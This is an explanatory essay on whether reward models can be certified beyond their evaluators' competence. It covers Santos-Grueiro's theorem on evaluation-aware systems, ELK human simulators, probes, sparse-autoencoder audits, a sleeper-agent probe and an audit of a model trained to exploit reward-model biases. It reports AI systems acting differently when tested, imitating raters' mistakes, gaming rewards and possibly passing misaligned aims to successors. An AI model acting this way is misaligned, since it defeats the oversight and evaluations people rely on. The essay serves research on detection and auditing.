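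Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, which observation can't supply. For example, one could assume that when a rater changes their mind after being shown a flaw, the second verdict is closer to what they want. Few people would dispute this, and developers rely on something like it whenever they prefer an expert's verdict to a hurried novice's. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. The result therefore shows that evidence about intent always rests partly on such assumptions, not that intent is unknowable.

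### A theorem about systems that notice tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns underdetermination into a theorem about testing AI systems. An evaluation regime E is a testing procedure that can observe only a finite set of interactions. A hypothesis θ is a full account of how the system behaves in every possible interaction, tested or not. Two hypotheses are equivalent under E if they give every possible set of test results D the same probability:

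$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

A hypothesis is verifiable under E only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. A system is "evaluation-aware" if its behaviour depends on some signal Z that carries information about whether a test is under way. The signal could be a phrase in the instructions or the style of the questions, and the system doesn't have to understand what a test is.

The theorem assumes that testers see only a finite set of interactions, that the possible hypotheses include systems that react to Z, and that two hypotheses agree on everything tested but differ elsewhere. No test under E can therefore tell those two apart.

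The last assumption nearly states the conclusion, and the proof would work without any signal. The signal adds a reason to take such pairs seriously and a reason why more tests of the same recognisable kind wouldn't help. In a simulated example, an agent crosses a grid with pools of lava, and the bridge has blue guardrails in every test layout. One version of the agent always avoids lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs, they failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time, respectively. In layouts where guardrails appeared only half the time, the careful version failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48%.

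Santos-Grueiro also trained a three-billion-parameter language model to behave this way. He used about 1,500 examples to teach it to print one label when told it was being evaluated and another when told it was deployed. On new requests with the same instructions, it printed the right label every time. When he reworded the instructions, it printed the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and neither label in two-thirds of the 2,880. The model seems to have learned the wording of the instructions more than the difference between evaluation and deployment.

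He takes this experiment as a reply to anyone who expects training to avoid such two-faced behaviour because it is more complicated. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset can produce the behaviour. But the dataset was designed to teach it, so the result is weak evidence about what training produces without such data.

In his own account of the theorem, he claims only that good results narrow the possibilities to a set of hypotheses that would all have produced them, and that people go wrong when they treat one of those hypotheses as established. He doesn't claim that behavioural tests are useless, that well-behaved systems are deceptive or that benchmarks are badly designed.

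### A reward model doesn't need to notice the test

The theorem concerns systems that act, whereas a reward model only scores outputs. A reward model that is a fixed function gives the same output the same score whether or not anyone is checking. One that reasons at length before scoring could react to signs of a test, so it might have both problems. Developers can also test a reward model on the same outputs it will score in use, which they can rarely do with an agent whose actions change its surroundings.

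This changes what a better test could achieve. Santos-Grueiro proves that the behaviour of an evaluation-aware system can't differ between testing and use by more than its signal allows. If I is the information that the signal carries about which of the two is happening, measured in natural units, and the two are equally likely beforehand, the difference in the probability of any action is at most

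$$\sqrt{2I}$$

When I is 0.02, the difference is 20 percentage points. If testers made tests indistinguishable from real use, both I and the difference would fall to zero. Doing the same for a fixed reward model would help much less. Even if every test output came from real use, the evaluators would still misjudge the hard ones, so they couldn't reliably tell whether the model had scored them correctly.

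So the theorem's central point, that different hypotheses can fit the same test results, still applies to reward models. Its main mechanism does not, because wrong verdicts replace the signal. The weakness of the language-model experiment also matters less here. His model behaved in two ways because it was trained to, and so is a reward model whose raters label easy outputs correctly and hard ones by how convincing they look.

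### Evidence that isn't a verdict

Developers don't have to rely on verdicts alone. Consistency checks and later outcomes can both sometimes catch a rater-imitating model.

Christiano and colleagues give an example of a consistency check. Suppose a certain kind of plan leads to undetectable tampering 49% of the time and really protects the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. People can recognise plans of this kind but don't know that they cause tampering. When the diamond looks safe, they think tampering and real protection equally likely. Over many such plans, a human simulator would therefore report tampering about 25% of the time, real protection about 25% of the time, and both almost never. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. A direct translator would report 49% and 1%, with no such pattern. Someone who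 studied the reports could notice that tampering and protection appear together suspiciously rarely, without knowing the truth about any single plan.

To use this on a reward model, testers would need it to report on several separate properties of an output, since one overall score can't show the pattern. The larger problem is that a model can learn to pass, for instance by starting from what people would believe and adjusting its answers until the suspicious pattern disappears. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They describe their argument as far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might make honesty take much less computation than cheating.

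Outcomes are stronger evidence, but someone still has to observe them. The camera in the vault was supposed to record the outcome, and a system could tamper with it. Adding sensors that monitor one another would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing, but they don't want safety to depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for ways to fool the sensors.

A defender of the argument can extend it to cover these checks. Let V′ be the verdict of evaluators who have run every consistency check and waited for every outcome. V′ is still wrong about some outputs, and a reward that copies V′ shares those errors yet passes every test the evaluators can set. This is correct, but the extended argument is much weaker. If a reward model is trained on novices' ratings, there is an obvious reason to expect it to copy novices. There is much less reason to expect it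 to copy the mistakes of experts whose ratings it was not trained on, or to match outcomes that nobody had recorded when training ended. Evidence kept out of training is valuable because a model that imitates its raters will probably fail tests based on it.

Two things can weaken that advantage. Developers may train on the new evidence, which makes copying V′ a likely result of training as well. Or the underlying language model may already have learned the experts' mistakes from their writing. If most specialists believe something false, a model could learn that belief from textbooks and pass an audit by those same specialists.

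### Can the horizon be pushed back far enough?

A second objection is that the verdicts don't go wrong in the way the argument requires. Judging an output is often easier than producing one, and evaluators can get help from critics, debates and better records.

The argument needs evaluators' errors to be systematic, meaning predictable from the output itself, because a reward model can't learn to copy random mistakes. The experiments on optimised outputs suggest that such errors exist, and a few kinds of convincing mistake can be enough once training optimises for high scores.

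Help does defeat the premise in one area, formal proof. Lean's kernel checks long or strange proofs as reliably as short, familiar ones. Apart from kernel bugs, V equals R* on validity for every formal proof. The reward R̂ is then identical to R*, and a test that uses the kernel's verdicts faces only the ordinary problem of induction. People still have to judge the formal statement itself.

For most other work, assistance extends what evaluators can judge but still leaves a limit. Noticing that a list of criteria is incomplete may take more knowledge than meeting every criterion on it. A reward model trained on bankers' ratings in 2006 would probably have favoured securities backed by American mortgages, and an assistant that checked each security against the bankers' own criteria might have agreed. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* describes the same problem, in which nobody thinks to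 ask whether the generator's design could help someone build a bomb.

How far evaluators can get also depends on the kind of work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that evaluators of conceptual research have little to rely on except people thinking about it, which is a weaker check than an experiment. The paper is still fairly hopeful, because AI systems that can do reliable experimental work could run many tests of the evaluation methods. Those tests would improve the verdicts on the remaining work if they can reveal the relevant errors.

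### Would training favour the intended standard?

The argument holds as long as a rater-imitating model is possible, but the level of concern should depend on how likely such a model is. One reason for optimism is that the intended standard might be simpler to learn. In the vault example, a human simulator has to model how people reason about everything they see, while a direct translator only has to match each human concept to the system's own representation of it.

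The dictionary may be longer than the model of human reasoning. If the AI system represents the vault atom by atom, the entry for "diamond" has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as one. A larger or stranger representation needs longer entries, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect a preference for simple reporters to fail if the system's representation of the world becomes complicated enough.

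"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers rewarding reporters that answer early in the system's calculations, since the system has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can work out what the camera shows. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, then steals it only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, what people will believe is settled before it is determined whether the diamond will be stolen. A reporter rewarded for answering early would say at that point that the diamond is safe.

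Other researchers have proposed further incentives, such as rewarding a reporter whose answers vary with the system's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a simulator could get round this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers would then vary without being any more honest.

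*ELK contest submission* instead proposes making the system predict the future from the reporter's answers. A human simulator would leave out whatever people can't detect, which would make the predictions worse, so training for accuracy would favour the direct translator. This is promising where there is something to predict and human concepts can express what matters. A reward model trained only on ratings has no later event to predict, so developers would have to train it on outcomes too for the incentive to apply. The answers might also carry hidden information in their phrasing, which would improve the predictions without making the answers true.

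Wrong labels make imitation more likely by an amount that is possible to estimate. Suppose 10,000 training labels include 100 systematic errors. A model that applies the true standard can't predict which labels are wrong, so the best it can do is expect each label to be right with 99% probability. By the standard measure of information, it would then take

$$10{,}000 \times \left(0.99\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.99} + 0.01\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.01}\right) \approx 808 \text{ bits}$$

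to correct its predictions. A model that copies the raters perfectly needs almost none. If training chose whichever explanation had the shortest total description, the true standard would win only if its own description were at least 808 bits shorter than the raters' standard, or about 100 characters of plain text. That isn't a large handicap, but it grows in proportion to the number of wrong labels, so with ten million labels and the same error rate it would be a thousand times larger. Real training doesn't minimise description length exactly, so the figure is only a rough guide. It does suggest that developers should leave out cases their raters can't judge, even if that makes the dataset smaller.

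A language model that has read a great deal probably has concepts of both a valid proof and a proof people would accept, so either could need only a short description. In experiments, large models often outperformed the weak supervisors whose labels they were trained on, but unsupervised methods sometimes found a political leaning when researchers wanted factual truth. These results make it hard to assume that a model will learn one concept rather than the other by default.

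### Confidence without certification

Engineers don't rule out every way a bridge could fail before they let traffic onto it, so certification in the sense the argument uses may be more than anyone needs. A developer might be satisfied with good reason to believe that a reward model follows the intended standard. The same construction limits how much of that reason can come from verdicts. By Bayes' rule, each test changes the odds between the two hypotheses as follows:

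$$\frac{P(R^* \mid \text{pass})}{P(\hat R \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(R^*)}{P(\hat R)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid R^*)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \hat R)}$$

If a test depends only on the evaluators' verdicts, a reward model that imitates those verdicts (R̂) is at least as likely to pass it as one that applies the intended standard (R*). The last fraction is therefore at most 1, so passing the test can't make R* more likely relative to R̂.

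Passing the test can still raise confidence in a reward model by making other faults less likely. Suppose a developer initially sees a 30% chance that the model applies the intended standard, a 30% chance that it imitates raters, and a 40% chance that it has some other fault, such as scoring long answers higher than raters would. The first two kinds of model always pass, and a model with another fault passes 10% of the time.

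| Evidence so far | Intended standard | Rater-imitating | Other fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Passes one verdict test | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Passes two | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.7% |
| Passes many | Just under 50% | Just under 50% | Close to 0% |

The developer's confidence has risen a long way and then stopped rising. Now suppose the developer tests the model against later outcomes, and a model with the intended standard passes 90% of the time while an imitator passes 30% of the time. One pass raises the odds that the model has the intended standard from even to 3 to 1, or 75%. Three independent passes raise them to 27 to 1, or 96%. If all three tests rely on the same measure and it has a flaw the imitator can exploit, the second and third passes add little evidence.

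Confidence can therefore be justified without certification, and the most important part of it here comes from evidence other than verdicts. To estimate how often imitators pass outcome tests for this calculation, a developer can observe the rate where experts know the right answers, but has to assume that it is similar where they don't. The starting 30% depends on beliefs about what training favours, which are still disputed. Whether 96% is enough depends on what the outputs are for. It would be ample for choosing between drafts of a letter, but far too low for approving a design that could start an epidemic.

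### Can each generation vouch for the next?

Some researchers hope to avoid judging very advanced systems directly. In a discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one reader proposed a kind of induction in which people check that today's model behaves as intended, then use it to help check a slightly more capable successor, and so on. For most of its training, the new model is less capable than the one checking it, so developers could set its values early. The reader argued that the starting point is secure because current models already behave well, and cited the sandwiching experiments as evidence that the inductive step works.

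The experiments provide weaker support than that suggests. Participants who used an assistant outperformed the assistant alone in the first experiment, but not in later ones. In every experiment, people could check the final answers. Proof by induction requires the step to hold every time, including for models that nobody can check independently.

How errors pass along the chain also matters. Suppose the first model makes systematic errors in 2% of its judgements that neither it nor its developers can detect. Each new model inherits those errors and would add new ones in another 3% of judgements, but its predecessor catches nine-tenths of the new ones, leaving 0.3%. After ten generations the error rate is 5%, although every model has passed inspection, and none of the original errors has been caught. If each new model instead corrected half of the errors it inherited, the rate would fall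 to about 0.6% and stay there. Whether the proposal makes reward models better or worse therefore depends on whether more capable models correct their predecessors' mistakes or learn to repeat them. One reason to expect repetition, given by Bowkis and colleagues, is that AI systems with shared weights, data and training methods may make related errors.

Evan Hubinger, who wrote the essay, agreed that this is the main plan and has a reasonable chance of working. His chief concern was that a misaligned model might deliberately shape its successor to share its aims, which would then be passed down the chain. He also thought the gap between successive models might grow. Another participant disputed that, because whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Hubinger added that Anthropic, where he works, still relied heavily on direct human review to catch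 problems.

For a reward model, the chain replaces the earlier verdicts with those of the last model. These become V, and the construction applies to them. The chain can still be useful if each model can judge outputs that its predecessor couldn't, but developers can confirm this only at the links where they have some independent evidence.

### Which version of the claim survives

If certifying a reward model means establishing strong, justified confidence in it, behavioural tests can do this for some work beyond its evaluators' competence. A proof checker can establish the validity of proofs that no mathematician could follow, and outcomes can expose a model that copied its raters' mistakes about software or the weather. If certifying means logical proof, no behavioural test can do it, but no finite test of a bridge or a vaccine meets that standard either.

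When evaluators share predictable errors on some outputs, and the reward model may have learned those errors, no test that depends only on those evaluators' verdicts can provide evidence that the model applies the intended standard rather than imitating them. This holds however many tests developers run and however they choose them. It also holds when the evaluators are AI systems or people with AI help, as long as the model may have learned their errors. Developers need either evidence that is independent of the imitated verdicts or good reason to think that training didn't produce an imitator.

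The claim applies most strongly where such evidence is scarcest. If no decisive experiment will ever test a theory of how AI systems work, or if a piece of policy advice can be followed only once, a developer may have only verdicts and consistency checks to rely on. A reward model that judged every such case correctly would then get no better test results than one that had learned what its evaluators find convincing.

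## Does looking inside the reward model help?

Developers who have a reward model's weights can record its activations as well as its scores. Activations are the numbers each layer of the network computes on the way from an output to a score. The argument that no behavioural test can certify a reward model doesn't apply to this evidence, and Santos-Grueiro himself suggests that verifying a system's aims would require information beyond its inputs and outputs.

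On every proof that raters judge accurately, a reward model that checks whether each step follows can give the same score as one that estimates how convinced a rater would be. Someone who could see how each model calculates its scores would know which one to trust with a proof that no rater can follow.

A reward model may represent both an output's validity and its appeal to raters, but base its score only on the appeal. Testers who find validity represented in the model's activations therefore still need to know which of the two the score depends on.

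### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations. If h is the list of activations for a proof, a typical probe computes

$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit labelled examples. Because the calculation is simple, a probe that works on new examples shows that the activations already held the information in an easily readable form. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) applied a simple classifier of this kind to the activations of a small language model solving competition mathematics problems. The classifier distinguished right solutions from wrong ones about 80% of the time.

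To audit a reward model, developers could train a probe on proofs that experts have marked, then run it on harder ones. If the reward model gave a proof a high score but the probe classified it as invalid, the proof would deserve a closer look. But a probe is a simple version of the reporter in the diamond example, and it too might learn what people would believe.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test for this. They trained language models to answer correctly when a question contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In Bob's addition problems, for example, the models accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

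They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case (here, a true statement) above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Probes trained on Bob's answers scored 53% on average against the truth, and probes trained on correct answers scored 87%. The best method closed 75% of that gap, although its training data included no hard questions and none of Bob's mistakes.

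This is encouraging because Bob's version resembles a reward model that imitates raters. However, these models were also trained to give correct answers for Alice, which favored keeping track of the truth. A reward model trained only on raters' labels doesn't get that training.

A probe's failure to find information in a model's activations is weak evidence that the information is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments on 72 combinations of task and model. In 5 of them, three ways of reading the model's activations all failed to recover an answer, yet researchers could still steer the model's output with information from those activations.

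### Searching for truth without labels

If labels might teach a probe to copy people's mistakes, one remedy is to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds the answer "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and records the activations for each. A probe turns these into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each answer is true. Training minimises the average of

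$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%. The second part stops the probe from calling everything 50%.

Across five language models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. When wrongly answered questions preceded the real one, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 82%. The method seemed to detect information inside the model that its answers no longer reflected.

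*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the probe need not find truth. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, fits the formula as well as truth does. If p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, both parts of the formula are zero. Which property the probe finds depends on which is most prominent in the activations.

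They confirmed this with film reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative. When they randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of the instructions, accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word. When the instructions included the opinion of Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies, the probes learned Alice's opinion. Probes on a reward model could likewise learn the rater's opinion, since "a rater would approve" and "a rater would reject" also have probabilities that add up to 100%.

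*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by dealing with distracting features, but notes that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either. When Mallen and colleagues ran contrast-consistent search on all their questions without labels, as its inventors intended, it closed only 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets make such methods look better than they are, because those sets contain no feature more prominent than truth.

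### What drives a reward score

Reward models are in one way easier to take apart than other language models, because their last step is usually a weighted sum. The final activations are themselves a sum of contributions c₁, c₂, … from the network's components. If u holds the weights of the last step, the score is

$$r = b+\sum_j u\cdot c_j$$

so it splits exactly into one number per component. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, did this for two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. One component in the final layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers, whichever quality the pairs tested.

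A large contribution doesn't mean that the score depends on that component. To test dependence, Nadaf swapped a component's activations between the better and the worse answer and measured how far the score moved. In one helpfulness pair, Skywork's final-layer component contributed 5.6 points, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping a component in the first layer moved the score by 30.3 points, which is less surprising given that all later layers build on the first. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. These figures come from only three pairs per model, but they are a good reason not to infer a component's causal effect from its contribution.

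A component has no obvious meaning, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. People or language models then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. If a feature has strength 3 on an answer and each unit adds 0.5 to the score, the feature contributes 1.5 points.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into a reward model, so that every score can be traced to named features. Among the features linked to human preference, one responds to guidance and encouragement, and another to mathematical reasoning and calculation. The second may respond just as strongly to a flawed proof as to a correct one, so its name doesn't show whether it tracks correctness. *SAFER* (2025) finds safety-related features in a reward model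 and also tests them, by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data.

The most practical results concern features that people already know to be irrelevant. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers added a warning to a correct answer about the signing of the Declaration of Independence and a reassuring sentence to the wrong one, and the reward model switched its preference. Edits that caused such switches activated an unusual set of sparse features, which were barely detectable in the raw activations. Suppressing those features substantially reduced wrong preferences without retraining the model. *SteerRM* (2026) applies a similar method to formatting.

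These corrections can work on outputs beyond the raters' competence, since anyone can see that a reassuring sentence doesn't make a proof more valid. But like invariance checks, they cover only influences that people already know shouldn't matter. To find out whether a score follows validity, testers would need a feature for validity itself, and they could easily mistake another feature for it. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward pieces of reasoning with 1,000 low-reward ones. The high-reward pieces tended to be longer, so a feature that separates the two groups may only detect whether a solution is complete.

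### Planted flaws and ordinary ones

Most of this evidence comes from faults that researchers planted. Wen and colleagues tested whether detectors that find planted faults also find faults that arise in ordinary training. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a language model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. To build the probe, they subtracted the activations for answering "yes" to a question about being a helpful AI from those for answering "no". The probe detected the flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3%, so it almost always ranked a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one.

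Wen and colleagues then used a similar probe on their own models, whose wrong answers had become more convincing after training on imperfect rewards. They replaced the probe's simple projection with a small neural network and tried many settings, but even the best result was little better than random guessing.

One explanation is that the trigger switched the sleeper agent's activations into a different state whenever it appeared. A model that has drifted towards convincing mistakes may have no such state. It may not even represent that its program is wrong, in which case no probe could read this from its activations. This is quite possible here, because Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut some problem descriptions short. Although the experiment examined the models that wrote the answers, not a reward model, a detector validated on reward models with planted biases may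 likewise fail on biases that were not planted.

### An audit for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a fault planted in a language model without knowing what it was. They trained the model to produce responses that reward models would score highly. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those biases, and it also began exploiting others that it had encountered only in the documents.

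Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included analyzing sparse features, searching the training data and trying unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its replies.

The result favours deeper access, but it doesn't show how much the activations contributed. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents about the biases in question, and ordinary training data might not contain such clues. There were also only four teams, so even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the single team to fail would be the one with the least access.

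The audit suggests an indirect way to study a reward model, although the audited model was not one itself. Training a language model against a reward model is in effect a search for whatever earns high scores. If the language model has learned a general concept of what earns them, auditors might find that concept in its activations, even when they can't judge its outputs.

### How do developers know what they have found?

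The main objection to internal evidence is that someone has to check it against known answers. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on proofs that experts can grade. Nearly all of those proofs that look valid to an expert are valid, and nearly all that look invalid are invalid, so the probe may be detecting either validity or the appearance of it. Developers can't measure its accuracy on the proofs where the two differ. Naming features has the same weakness, because raters who can't tell a valid proof from a convincing one would read the texts that activate a feature for convincingness and label it "valid proof".

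Developers would therefore rely on probes to work on cases unlike those they were trained on, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task often fail on others, and that probes restricted to a few activations use almost entirely different ones for each task. However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports reasonable transfer with limited supervision.

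*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) helps to reconcile them. In a model with 70 billion parameters, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on examples from every domain worked on all of them, so a shared direction for truth does exist, but finding it required labelled examples of sycophantic lying too. The failure was also worse in chat models than in the base models they came from. A probe trained on ordinary facts may therefore fail when the truth differs from what people approve of, and those are the cases where an auditor of reward models needs it most.

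### Do mechanisms carry over better than scores?

Defenders of internal evidence reply that knowing how a system works can justify predictions that test results alone can't. Someone who tests a calculator on a thousand short sums learns little about how it will handle sums of forty digits. Someone who reads its program can be fairly sure it will get them right if it uses the ordinary rule for carrying digits, and will know it fails if it only looks up stored answers. Nobody can yet read a reward model so completely, but a partial reading might still predict its behavior better than test scores do.

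Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that looking inside a model helps. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they looked for the part of a model's activations that controls its answer, then used that part to predict whether the answer was right. On unfamiliar kinds of input, this worked better than methods that ignored cause and effect.

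Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried the idea on two language models that judged their own programs. To find the part of the activations that controlled the verdict, the researchers copied a small piece from the judgement of one program into the judgement of another, and searched for a piece that transferred the verdict. They then trained probes on one programming language and tested how well the probes could tell right verdicts from wrong ones in another.

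| AUROC for spotting correct verdicts | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated probability | 64% | 64% | 54% | 54% |
| Probe on all activations | 76% | 67% | 77% | 67% |
| Probe on the controlling part | 76% | 73% | 71% | 65% |

For Qwen3-Coder, the controlling part transferred better to a new language, and random parts of the same size did much worse. The controlling part had no such advantage for gpt-oss. When the researchers trained Qwen3-Coder's probes on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical programming tasks, every probe fell to between 45 and 49%, no better than guessing.

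In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the part that controls the verdict changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet reading that part gave almost no information about whether the verdict was right. Developers can therefore find what produces a judgement without learning whether to trust it. When the methods had to rank programs written for the same problem, as a reward model does, their AUROC in a new language was only 58 to 64%. Much of their apparent skill came from recognising which problems were hard.

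### What would decide between them?

The dispute is about prediction, so researchers could settle much of it with a forecasting contest. They would train pairs of reward models on proofs, with one model in each pair learning from correct labels and the other from the labels of raters who make the same mistakes. The two models would score easy proofs alike. One group of testers would see only those scores, and another would also see the models' activations. Each group would forecast which model would go wrong on hard proofs, and the researchers would check the forecasts using a proof checker such as Lean.

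Testers who guessed would have about a 1% chance of picking the right model in at least nine of ten pairs, so even a small contest could show whether internal evidence helps. The raters' mistakes should be ones that people make in practice, because detectors of planted flaws have already failed on ordinary flaws. The researchers should also widen the gap between easy and hard proofs in stages. If forecasts from activations stay accurate while forecasts from scores get worse, mechanisms do carry over better. If both get worse together, the objection stands, and probes, like other tests, work only as far as people can check them.

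The contest should include reward models that developers have already corrected with the help of a probe. Training a model until the probe no longer detects a fault may remove the fault, or may only leave it in a form that the probe can't detect. Testers could tell which happened by using a second probe that was not used in the training, together with the proof checker's results on the hard proofs.
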